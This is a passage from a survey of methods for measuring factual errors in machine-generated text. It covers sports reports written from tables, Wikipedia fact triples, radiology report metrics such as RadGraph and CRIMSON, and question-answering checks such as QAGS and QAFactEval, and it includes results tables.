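| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Laval, program only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Eurecom | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The best automatic method, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used a rule-based program to turn the table into simple, true sentences about the game. For each sentence in the report, the method selected the true sentences closest to it in meaning and gave them, along with the report's sentence, to a language model, which marked the wrong words. Unlike RG's classifier, this model was trained on false statements, both artificial ones and those in the 60 annotated reports. It found 75% of the name errors and 78% of the number errors, about twice RG's share in the earlier test, though the two were tested on different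 reports. It found only 51% of the word errors and no context errors, which is unsurprising because it checked each sentence separately.

Eurecom's method was closer to RG. It extracted claims, identified the statistic each one referred to and looked it up. It covered only numbers and a few words, such as "defeated", and found 21% of the number errors.

Laval's combined method had about the same recall as a single annotator working without help under the original protocol. The program found only half of the errors, so the person must have found many of the rest. The program's highlights probably saved time more than they improved accuracy.

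None of the automatic methods found 84 of the 622 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted these by the kind of sentence in which they occurred:

| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Buddy Hield gets Eric Gordon's statistics |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 | The Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" |
| "Only other" | 14 | Ben McLemore is the "only other Net" with ten or more points |
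| Data from outside the game | 11 | An average over earlier games |
| Group of players | 6 | Two players wrongly described as a duo |

To check an "only other" statement, the program must confirm that McLemore played for the Nets and scored at least ten points, find every teammate who also scored at least ten, and make sure the report has already mentioned them all. Ordinary numbers made up only 8% of the 84 errors, compared with 33% of all the errors in the test.

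Every method missed these 84 errors, but a developer using only one method would miss far more. The best automatic method missed about 190. Thomson and Reiter also expected the difficult kinds of error to make up a growing share as systems got better at avoiding simple ones.

### Errors by language models that write from tables

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, applied a version of the protocol to two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models received a log of all the plays in a game, usually more than 450, instead of a table of totals. Each model wrote about 30 reports from each of three versions of the log, and an annotator marked 3,312 errors in the 180 reports. The table shows the errors per 100 words.

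| Format of the log | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions of the plays | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table with a column for each kind of detail | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON, which labels and nests every detail | 2.17 | 2.14 |

The older RotoWire systems made roughly 6 to 8 errors per 100 words, assuming reports of 300 words. With the original log, the language models were hardly better. With JSON, they made about a third as many errors, even though the JSON log was five to six times as long as the original. Reports based on JSON still had four to five times as many errors per 100 words as the sportswriters' reports, not counting the sportswriters' uncheckable statements. The comparison with the older systems is rough, because the input was different and the newer study also counted subjective phrases such as "pivotal moment".

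The types of error had changed somewhat. Wrong numbers and wrong descriptions of plays were common, while context errors and uncheckable claims were rare. One report had a team "tie the game" at 130–129, when the score was actually 123–123. In a few cases, both models credited LeBron James with baskets that a less famous teammate had scored. The original log abbreviates first names, which may explain why Qwen sometimes named players who were on neither team.

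One of the researchers annotated all 180 reports, and a second person checked nine. They agreed on 96% of the number errors but only 31% of the subjective wording, so the counts of number errors are the most reliable.

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often smaller language models miscopy a table value or leave out one they need. On ToTTo, where a model describes part of a Wikipedia table, 18% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained such an error. On questions about tables, the rate ranged from 6% to 46% across nine models. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or invent anything reduced its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Of its responses with an error, 47% still reached the right answer, so a test that checks only final answers would miss them.

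Further training on a task can make a model's output less factually accurate. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) tested LLaDA, a model that refines a whole text in several passes instead of writing it word by word. After additional training on table descriptions, the model followed the expected format better, but the number of faithful outputs fell from 14 to 8 out of 30, and 12 had a wrong entity. With so few outputs, the drop could be due to chance.

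Wrong numbers also remain common in longer reports. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation* (2026) tested systems that turn several tables into reports with charts. GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Sonnet scored 53 to 55 for their numbers and 74 to 76 for structure. The paper's proposed method checks figures with database queries while writing. Invented numbers made up 24.6% of that method's main faults, compared with 38.5% for the best competing system. That share would also fall if other faults became more common, so the method may not produce fewer wrong numbers.

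### Language models that check text against data

Language models can also annotate errors in place of people. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses one to label errors as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. These categories are similar to those used for basketball reports.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable such marks are. They had six language models and a group of screened crowdworkers mark errors in 1,200 short texts that other models had written from data about weather, phones and football matches. The best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers then checked a sample of the marks. They judged 45% of the crowdworkers' marks on these texts correct, and about half of the models' marks, though the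 models' sample also included a task on propaganda.

Some of the models' false alarms were about harmless rounding. Others were misreadings of the data, such as an output stating that there were no wind speed measurements when there were.

Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the better models. The crowdworkers' cost of about $0.50 per text was far below the US$30 per basketball report, but the basketball reports were more than twice as long and had three annotators each. The crowdworkers' marks were so inaccurate that a metric could agree with them closely and still be wrong about half the time.

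Giving the judge more information may help. Yang and colleagues found that even a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could be influenced by the response it was checking and miss errors in it. They therefore also gave it the correct answer to the question about the table, and its verdicts were right 93% of the time. Someone checking a newly written report doesn't have such an answer. Yang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to find these errors without the correct answer, and it reached an average F1 score of 78%.

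## Comparing extracted facts: Wikipedia text and radiology reports

The relation generation metric turns a basketball report into records and looks them up in a table. Most texts have no such table, but a program can extract facts from both the generated text and a trusted text, usually the reference, and compare the two sets.

### Fact triples from Wikipedia

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, tried this on a program that writes the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, born on, August 4 1961). Let $F_T$ be the facts in the reference and $F_G$ those in the generated text. The metric keeps only the facts whose subject and relation appear in both sets, which leaves $F'_T$ and $F'_G$, and computes

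$$\text{factual accuracy} = \frac{|F'_T \cap F'_G|}{|F'_G|}$$

Suppose the reference is "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the generated text is "Brad Pitt was born in 1961". The extracted triples are (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963) and (Brad Pitt, born in, 1961). Both triples are kept for comparison because they have the same subject and relation, but their objects differ, so the score is 0. ROUGE-1 is 0.83 because five of the six words match.

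The program made a similar mistake with the actor Peter Duryea, giving his birth year as 1907, which was his father's, instead of 1939. If the metric extracts a birth date, a death date and an occupation from both texts, two of the three match and the score is 0.67.

The metric compares only facts whose subject and relation appear in both texts, so it ignores most invented details. If the reference doesn't mention a marriage, an invented one has no effect on the score. The metric also counts a different object as an error even when both objects could be correct. A summary that calls someone a director scores lower if the reference describes them only as an actor.

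To train the extractor, Goodrich and colleagues matched Wikipedia articles with Wikidata, a free database of facts. When an article mentioned two things that Wikidata links, such as a person and a birthplace, the link became a training example. A neural network then learned to extract triples from an article. The best version first removed sentences without names. Of the triples it extracted, 72% were in the answer key built from Wikidata, and it found 61% of the triples in the key. Its true precision is probably higher than 72%, because Wikidata is incomplete. The extractor was much better at birth dates (F1 of 0.96) than at film casts (0.54).

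In one test, Goodrich and colleagues swapped dates, places and people in real Wikipedia openings. The altered texts still scored 97 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, but 47 to 65 on the versions of the fact-comparison metric that used trained extractors. It is unclear what a perfect metric would have scored them, because the paper lists an "expected accuracy" of 31 but defines it as the share of facts that were corrupted, which would imply a perfect metric's score of 69.

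In the other test, four people rated the factual accuracy of 30 generated texts about actors and 30 on random topics. The table shows the Spearman correlation between metric scores and their ratings.

| Metric | Actors | Random topics |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.583 | 0.384 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| Triples, one pair of names at a time | 0.523 | 0.250 |
| Triples, whole text | 0.645 | 0.314 |
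| Triples, only sentences with names | 0.668 | 0.453 |

The best version beat ROUGE-2 by 0.03 and 0.02, which could easily be chance with 30 texts. The raters were also told to ignore claims that the reference neither supported nor contradicted, which favors a metric that ignores them too. The evidence that triples reveal swapped facts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they beat ROUGE on errors that a program makes itself.

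### Checking whether each name and number occurs in the source

A simpler method doesn't require extracting relations or having a reference. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (2024), a study of court-judgment summaries, uses two such metrics. NumPrec is the share of numbers in the summary that also appear in the judgment, and NEPrec is the share of names that do. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026) applied NEPrec to summaries of Indian judgments. They note that it depends on how well another program recognizes names.

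Both metrics raise false alarms when the same fact is written in two ways, like "3 pm" and "15:00" in Amrhein and Sennrich's check of translated numbers. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* notes that "ten thirty" can mean 10:30 or $10.30, and argues that 1.39 billion should count as correct when the expected answer is 1.4 billion. For names, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) accepts partial matches, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The same rule would presumably accept "Michelle Obama" when the source mentions only Barack Obama.

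Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, use more elaborate rules for numbers. A number in the summary counts as matched if it meets any of four conditions:

- It equals a number in the source or reference once both are in the same format, as with "2,500" and "2.5K".
- It is within 5% of one.
- It follows from numbers in the source by arithmetic, such as a half-year total from two quarters.
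- It is the same date in another form.

These rules would flag a takeover price of $4.2 billion when the source has $2.8 billion. Taken literally, they would also accept 1961 for 1963, a difference of only 0.1%, or 350 households for 340. The program records what each number describes but uses this only to choose among possible matches, so a company's revenue could still pass as the takeover price.

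CHI combines its score for numbers with similar scores for names and relations. On 16 summarization systems, CHI's system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE. The scores for numbers are hard to interpret. They nominally range from 0 to 1, but if the source and reference contain only the $2.8 billion figure, a summary that repeats it scores about 0.50 and one with $4.2 billion scores about 0.30.

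Matching also misses errors in which a name or number from the original text is in the wrong role. One of the texts that Goodrich and colleagues altered stated that Barack was born on August 4, 1961 in Honolulu and married Michelle on October 3, 1992 in Chicago. In the altered version, he was born on October 3 in Chicago and married on August 4 in Honolulu. Every name and number still occurs in the original, so NumPrec and NEPrec would both be 100%.

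Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, reversed the check to find omissions. Their systems turn a small set of triples into a few sentences, which should mention every subject and object in the input. *Entity-based semantic adequacy* is the share of these entities that the text mentions. The program that finds the mentions allows for spelling differences, synonyms, pronouns and date formats. Even so, it found only 74% of the mentions that people had marked, and 75% of those it reported were correct.

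Among 16 systems from a 2020 competition, the metric flagged at least one omitted entity in 9% to 22% of the texts from the eight systems with the best BLEU scores. The range was only 3% to 7% for four rule-based systems, although all four ranked in the lower half by BLEU. When Faille and colleagues checked samples by hand, 52% to 100% of the flagged omissions were false alarms for three of the most complete systems, compared with 13% for the weakest system they checked. The metric is therefore better at identifying poor systems than at finding the few omissions in a good system's texts.

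The metric also can't detect whether the text connects the entities correctly. In one input, an institute is in Bangalore and the council that accredited it is in Mumbai. The generated text puts the institute in Mumbai, and the metric counts Mumbai as correctly mentioned. Faille and colleagues examined 41 texts that had the lowest human rating for meaning but mentioned over 90% of their entities. In 25 of them, nothing was missing but the meaning was wrong.

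### Turning a radiology report into a list of findings

Chest X-ray reports suit fact extraction better than Wikipedia text does, because they cover a limited range of findings and radiologists word them in fairly standard ways. A report that gives the wrong side of the body or the wrong size for a nodule can also change a patient's treatment.

Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, studied programs that condense a radiologist's findings into a short conclusion. One reference summary listed a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and fluid around both lungs. A summary with the false statement "no pneumothorax" scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while a correct but wordier one scored 0.44.

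Their alternative uses CheXpert, a rule-based program that labels reports for 14 common observations. It turns each summary into a list of variables $v_1, \dots, v_m$, such as whether pneumonia is present. The factual accuracy of a summary is the share of variables that have the same value in the reference. But most conditions are absent from most reports, so this score tends to be high. With the nine variables that Zhang and colleagues used for their Stanford data, the "no pneumothorax" summary would still match the reference on eight, for a score of 0.89.

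They therefore report a *factual F1*, which is the F1 score for each condition over all the test summaries, averaged across conditions. A system that never reports a pneumothorax gets zero for that condition, even if it is rare.

Zhang and colleagues also used factual accuracy as a reward in training. On the Stanford data, this raised factual F1 from 55.9 to 65.9. Rewarding ROUGE-L instead raised it to 63.2, so overlap with the reference was a useful training signal here despite the pneumothorax example. Two radiologists compared 50 summaries from a model trained with both rewards to those from the original model. They judged the new summary more correct in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to raise its CheXpert-based score.

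Factual F1 measures only whether a condition is present, so a summary that moves a pneumothorax from the right lung to the left gets a full score.

### RadGraph and the wrong side of the body

*RadGraph* (2021) represents a report as a graph. Radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations in 500 reports, and a neural network learned to do the same. According to *Error Correction in Radiology Reports* (2024), an entity is either a body part or an observation, and an observation can be definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation links an observation to its location, a modifier to the word it modifies, or one observation to another that it suggests.

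To calculate RadGraph F1, a program builds a graph for each report and counts the matching entities and relations. Two entities match if they have the same wording and type, and two relations match if they have the same type and link matching entities. RadGraph F1 is the average of the F1 scores for entities and relations.

Suppose the reference has "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung) and the generated report has "right" instead of "left". If the program treats each word as an entity, three of the four entities match. The three relations link "small" to "effusion", "left" to "pleural" and "effusion" to "pleural", and two of them match. The score is the average of 0.75 and 0.67, or 0.71.

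A correct report might use the phrase "small effusion on the left". This omits "pleural" and links "effusion" directly to "left", so its F1 is 0.86 for entities but only 0.40 for relations, and its overall score is 0.63. A graph shows when the side is wrong, but the metric still depends on wording and gives a wrong side no more weight than any other difference.

### Radiologists' error counts

The usual test for these metrics is ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 chest X-ray reports and marked each error as clinically significant or not. According to *RadRef* (2026), these are real reports, each matched to another patient's X-ray. For each of 50 X-rays, the researchers retrieved four reports that scored highly against the correct one, each on a different metric. The errors therefore come from mismatched patients and may differ from those of a program that writes reports.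 Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* instead describes the reports as AI-generated, and concludes that automated scores misinterpreted or overlooked clinical errors.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) compared metrics with the radiologists' counts of significant errors for each of the four sets of 50 retrieved reports. The table gives the lowest and highest absolute values of Kendall's $\tau$ across the sets. CheXbert is a neural successor to CheXpert. GREEN and CRIMSON use language models to find errors.

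| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| CheXbert | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GREEN, score | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| GREEN, number of errors | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON, score | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| CRIMSON, errors weighted by severity | 0.77 | 0.80 |

ROUGE-L equalled or beat RadGraph F1 in three of the four sets, so extracting facts gave no clear advantage over counting words. The uncertainty is large because each set has 50 reports.

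Findings on RadCliQ, which combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph F1, also conflict. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reports that RadCliQ followed radiologists' evaluations most closely, but in the comparison by Baharoon and colleagues, its $\tau$ was only 0.12 to 0.35.

*RadEval* (2025) compared metrics with another set of error counts. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) describes this set as 624 pairs of reports, with three model-generated candidates for each reference. Across all pairs, GREEN's scores fell as significant errors rose, while ROUGE, BERTScore, RadGraph and BLEU showed no significant relation. CheXbert gave higher scores to reports with more errors. When *RadEval* compared only reports on the same patient study, BERTScore and BLEU were among the best metrics, along with GREEN. Like BARTScore in the BUMP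 test, BERTScore and BLEU could help to choose between versions of one report but not to decide whether a single report is safe.

### Language models that count significant errors

GREEN uses a language model to list a report's errors and mark each as significant or not. CRIMSON, which uses GPT-5.2, has more detailed rules. It extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment, 0.25 if minor and 0 if expected at the patient's age. For findings that appear in both reports, it then checks details such as location, severity and measurements.

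A significant error in such a detail carries a penalty of 0.5. Naming the wrong lung is always a significant error. A measurement error is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one. Reporting an 8 mm nodule as 11 mm therefore carries no penalty, but reporting it as 13 mm does.

Let $w_i$ be the weight of a finding that appears in both reports and $E_i$ the total cost of its errors. If $F$ is the total weight of invented findings and $W$ that of all findings in the reference, the score is

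$$S = \frac{1}{W}\left(\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{w_i + E_i} - F\right)$$

A further formula keeps negative scores above −1. Suppose the only finding is a nodule with weight 0.5. A report that puts it in the wrong lung scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, while one that omits it scores 0. Baharoon and colleagues reason that a partly wrong finding still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem. That makes sense if a radiologist checks every report, but much less sense if nobody does.

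CRIMSON's designers also wrote 30 test cases in which a metric must rank reports as three radiologists did. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN passed 10, and no other metric passed more than 8. Only CRIMSON and GREEN passed any of the three cases about location, and both passed all three. On the three cases about measurements, GREEN, RadGraph, BLEU and ROUGE-L each passed one. The designers chose cases that illustrate CRIMSON's own principles, so its perfect result is weak evidence. Some cases also require nearly equal scores for reports that radiologists consider equivalent, so a metric can fail because a harmless difference changes its score.

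In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models and found that they detected real errors well but also penalized harmless rewording too heavily. Training much smaller models on 4,000 synthetic pairs of reports reduced the problem. The line between significant and harmless differences is hard to learn from ReXVal itself because, as *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out, the dataset has the radiologists' error counts but not their reasons.

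CRIMSON's rules apply to chest X-rays, and expert error counts for other scans are scarce. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) used a dataset of reports on various scans. Experts had given these reports only overall scores, so the study used GPT-4.1 to inject one to three significant errors into each report. As is usual with injected errors, these may be easier to find than real ones.

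All of these metrics also need a radiologist's report for comparison, which a hospital doesn't have when a program writes the first draft. *RadRef* instead uses a medical model's reading of the X-ray. Its evaluation on ReXVal covers only invented and omitted findings, leaving out errors such as naming the wrong side of the body.

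## Asking the same questions of the summary and the source: QAGS and its successors

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) give a real example of a summarization program misreporting its source. A news article reported that the world's oldest person had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898. The program wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898". Because that date appears in the article, a check that only looks for matching numbers would miss the error. Using each text to answer the question "When did she die?" exposes the error, because the answers differ.

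### How QAGS scores a summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned this idea into a metric called QAGS. It works as follows:

1. A program picks up to ten names and noun phrases from the summary.
2. For each phrase, a neural network generates ten questions that the phrase should answer.
3. QAGS removes duplicates, very short questions and questions that a second network can't answer from the summary. It keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
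4. The second network answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. It can only copy a run of words from the text or report that there is no answer.
5. QAGS measures the word overlap between the two answers and averages the results.

If $a_k$ is the answer to question $k$ from the summary, $b_k$ the answer from the source and $K$ the number of questions, then

$$\text{QAGS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_1(a_k, b_k), \qquad F_1(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{number of shared words}}{\text{words in } a + \text{words in } b}$$

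Suppose QAGS asked only two questions about the sentence on the oldest person:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the world's oldest person die? | March 5, 1898 | a few weeks after celebrating her 117th birthday | 0 |
| Who died on March 5, 1898? | the world's oldest person | the world's oldest person | 1 |

The score is 0.5. The second question repeats the wrong date, so a stricter network might find no answer to it in the article, which would lower the score to 0.

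Word overlap is a crude way to compare answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the summary calls an attacker Faisal Khan instead of Usman Khan, but the answers still get half the points because they share a surname. A full date with only the year wrong would get two thirds. In another example, the question is where researchers found some mummified birds. The answers "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" are both right but score 0 because they share no words.

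### How closely QAGS followed human judgments

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on 235 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from one system and 239 XSum summaries from another. Three crowd workers checked whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article, and each summary's human score was the share of its sentences that the majority judged consistent. Because XSum articles lack many of the facts in their reference summaries, the researchers put the reference summary back at the top of each XSum article for both the workers and QAGS.

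The table shows the Pearson correlation with the human scores.

| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| BLEU, single words | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| BLEU, standard version | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, QAGS accounts for about 30% of the variation in the human scores, compared with 9% for the best of the other metrics. On XSum it accounts for only 3%, and its lead over ROUGE-1 could easily be due to chance.

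The CNN/Daily Mail result did not hold for the systems in the FRANK study, where QAGS had a partial correlation of only 0.13. Wang and colleagues suspected that QAGS did well in their test because summarizers trained on CNN/Daily Mail often merge two sentences incorrectly, which changes the answers to questions about them.

Asking more questions raised the correlation on CNN/Daily Mail from 0.41 with ten questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. A better question-answering network did not help, and the best one tested lowered the correlation to 0.51.

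Wang and colleagues also checked 400 of the XSum questions by hand. About 9% were nonsensical. The network gave a wrong answer from the summary in 2% of cases and from the article in 33%. In another 8%, both answers were right but worded too differently to match. Many mismatches therefore did not reflect factual errors in the summary.

### What FEQA, QuestEval and QAFactEval changed

FEQA, which appeared at about the same time, answers questions only from the source. It hides a phrase in a summary sentence, turns the sentence into a question and treats the hidden phrase as the summary's answer. Durmus and colleagues report correlations with human judgments of 0.32 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.26 on XSum, compared with 0.12 and −0.03 for ROUGE-1 computed against the article. They left out sentences copied from the article, so their figures are not comparable with those for QAGS. FEQA also performed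 poorly in FRANK.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) also generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, which reveals omissions. A trained network gives more weight to questions that human-written summaries tend to answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of the score on these questions and the score on questions generated from the summary.

The half that tests for omissions checks only whether the summary contains an answer, not whether the answer is right. One article describes a ceremony at Buckingham Palace. A summary that wrongly places the ceremony at St James's Palace still answers the question of where it took place, so its score on that half doesn't drop.

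The additional questions made QuestEval a better measure of overall quality but a worse check of facts. The table shows how well the metrics correlate with human ratings of consistency on SummEval and on Wang and colleagues' XSum summaries.

| Version | SummEval | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| QuestEval, both kinds of question | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval, questions from the summary only | 0.47 | 0.33 |
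| QuestEval, questions from the source only | 0.31 | 0.14 |

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the components of such metrics one at a time on SummaC, a benchmark of six sets of summaries labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. Their best combination of components had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the validation data. The table shows how far accuracy fell when they replaced only one component.

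| Component | Best choice | Replacement | Accuracy with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | All noun phrases | Names only | 66.4% |
| Question generator | BART, trained to turn statements into questions | T5, trained on questions about Wikipedia | 67.0% |
| Question answerer | Electra, large version | UnifiedQA | 75.7% |
| Comparison of answers | A network trained on human ratings | Word overlap | 71.7% |
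| Unanswerable questions | Drop if the summary has no answer, score 0 if the source has none | Neither rule | 67.4% |

Names alone gave about three questions per summary, compared with more than ten for noun phrases. The choice of answering network mattered least, which agrees with the QAGS experiments.

The rule about unanswerable questions helps catch errors like the one about the oldest person, because it lets the network return "no answer." A network that had to give a date of death might well return March 5, 1898, and the error would then count as a match.

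On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment metric. Combining QAFactEval with an entailment model and tuning the combination on human labels raised the result to 79.5%. But on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, QAFactEval reached only 63.1%.

### Whether the questions locate the error

The main argument for these metrics is that a reader can see what was checked. An editor can't tell from a score of 0.6 which word to correct, but might be able to from a list of questions with the answers from the summary and the source. In the example about the attacker, comparing the answers showed that the summary had the wrong first name and the wrong building.

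*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tests whether the mismatched answers point to the wrong words. QuestEval and QAFactEval give every name and noun phrase its own score before averaging. The paper compares these scores with human annotations of the wrong words in three sets of summaries, 346 in total. For comparison, it also tests the entailment metric DAE and a trivial method that flags a phrase if it contains an important word that is not in the article.

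No method was best on all three sets for whole summaries. On single phrases, both question-based metrics did worse than the trivial method on every set. The F1 scores in the table cover only phrases that both metrics evaluated. This favours the two metrics, because QAFactEval had discarded about 30% of the phrases along with their questions.

| Method | XSum, first set | XSum, second set | CNN/Daily Mail |
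|---|---|---|---|
| Word not in the article | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The first set has only 46 summaries, and the difference between QAFactEval and the trivial method on it was not statistically significant. The test also left out errors in verbs and prepositions, which the question-based metrics don't check. About a quarter of the wrong words were outside names and noun phrases.

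The main cause is that a question about a correct phrase often repeats an error from elsewhere in the summary. In one example, someone collects matchbox labels, and the summary adds "for the past 15 years", which is not in the article. The question about the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" An accurate network finds no answer in the article, so the metric marks the correct phrase "matchbox labels" as wrong. The question "Who died on March 5, 1898?" also repeats an error from its summary.

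Questions about faulty summaries often repeat the summaries' errors. In the second XSum set, 99% of QAFactEval's questions about such summaries repeated an error, as did 48% of QuestEval's. On CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval passed 93% of correct phrases when the question was free of errors, but only 65% when the question contained an invented detail.

This problem doesn't affect the verdict on the whole summary, because a question can inherit an error only if the summary contains one, and such a summary should be rejected anyway. But it does make errors harder to locate. QAFactEval uses the question generator that worked best in tests on whole summaries, and that generator makes the problem worse by writing unusually long questions that copy most of the sentence.

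Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be ambiguous. If a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, the question could be "Where was there heavy rain?" The article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, and if the network answers with those counties, a correct summary looks wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues then wrote 2,186 questions themselves, in short, medium and long versions, for phrases in 150 summaries. At all three lengths, their questions located errors no better than QAFactEval's own. Picking the best question for each phrase afterwards helped, but that requires knowing where the errors are. They conclude that better models will not solve the problem and recommend entailment methods instead. They argue that a question containing nearly the whole sentence is already a weak test of entailment.

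Their experiment tests how accurately the metric labels each phrase, not what a person could learn from the questions. An editor who sees that the article has no answer to "Who died on March 5, 1898?" may well suspect the date. But the results do rule out highlighting or correcting the flagged phrases automatically.

### Question-based checks with language models

A general language model can generate and answer questions without special training. Gilhuly and Shahzad had GPT-3.5-Turbo write yes-or-no questions about a summary, along with an answer key, and then answer them from the summary and from the article. The only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown", so they are easy to compare and differences in wording don't matter.

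The check was still unreliable. The answers from the summary matched the model's own answer key only 83% to 87% of the time. One summarizer just copied two sentences from the article, so its summaries should have scored 100% for consistency, but the check gave them 80%. When the same model instead listed the facts in these summaries and checked each against the article, they scored 88%.

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) is a check for people who can't read the translation they are about to send. A language model, Llama-3 70B, generates questions from the English original and answers them twice, first from the original and then from the translation after it has been machine-translated back into English. The user sees the questions with both sets of answers. Because the questions come from the original, errors in the translation can't carry over into them.

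Injected errors had a strong effect on AskQE's scores. The average overlap between answers was 0.82 for translations with a misspelling and 0.50 for those with a changed meaning. Errors made by real translation systems in biomedical texts had a much smaller effect. The average was 0.74 for translations without errors and 0.69 for those with a critical error.

In a simulation, Ki and colleagues used the scores to accept or reject these biomedical translations. AskQE agreed with the decisions based on human annotations in 75.8% of cases, compared with 63.8% for XCOMET. But a rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed reached 74.2%. Translations had only 3.4 questions on average, so that rule must have accepted nearly all of them. AskQE's result is therefore weak evidence that it would improve decisions.

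Medical summaries for the public pose a different problem because they often add definitions and background that the scientific abstract lacks. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation. For explanations, it also searches medical textbooks and a clinical reference work for the answers. The table gives the ROC AUC on three sets of summaries.

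| Metric | PlainFact | CELLS | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlainQAFact | 96.4% | 93.8% | 66.1% |
| QAFactEval | 96.4% | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| QuestEval | 70.1% | 66.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2% | 99.3% | 75.7% |

In PlainFact and CELLS, people wrote the accurate summaries, and GPT-4o produced the inaccurate ones by making every sentence wrong. Such summaries are far easier to detect than one with a single wrong number. FareBio contains summaries written by language models, with the models' own errors, and the metrics rank in almost the reverse order on it. The exact ranking is uncertain because FareBio includes only 33 inaccurate summaries and You and Guo consider its labels incomplete. Even so, high scores on the other two sets are a poor guide to performance on real errors.

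Searching for outside evidence helped PlainQAFact evaluate the added explanations. Its ROC AUC on these sentences was 73% with the abstract alone and 81% with all the sources. It still failed in some cases, such as when irrelevant search results led to a wrong answer.

*IUQ* (2026) uses questions to check long answers that have no source. The language model answers questions about each of its claims without seeing its original answer, then estimates how far the new answers contradict the claims. This can expose a detail that the model made up to fit its own text. But if the model has learned a wrong date, it will probably give the same date both times, and the check will find no contradiction.

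## Testing whether the source supports the text: from FactCC to MiniCheck

Entailment checkers estimate directly whether the source supports the text, without using questions. The neural networks they use already existed for short texts. Crowd workers had produced large collections of sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Networks trained on these pairs could assign the labels almost as well as people.

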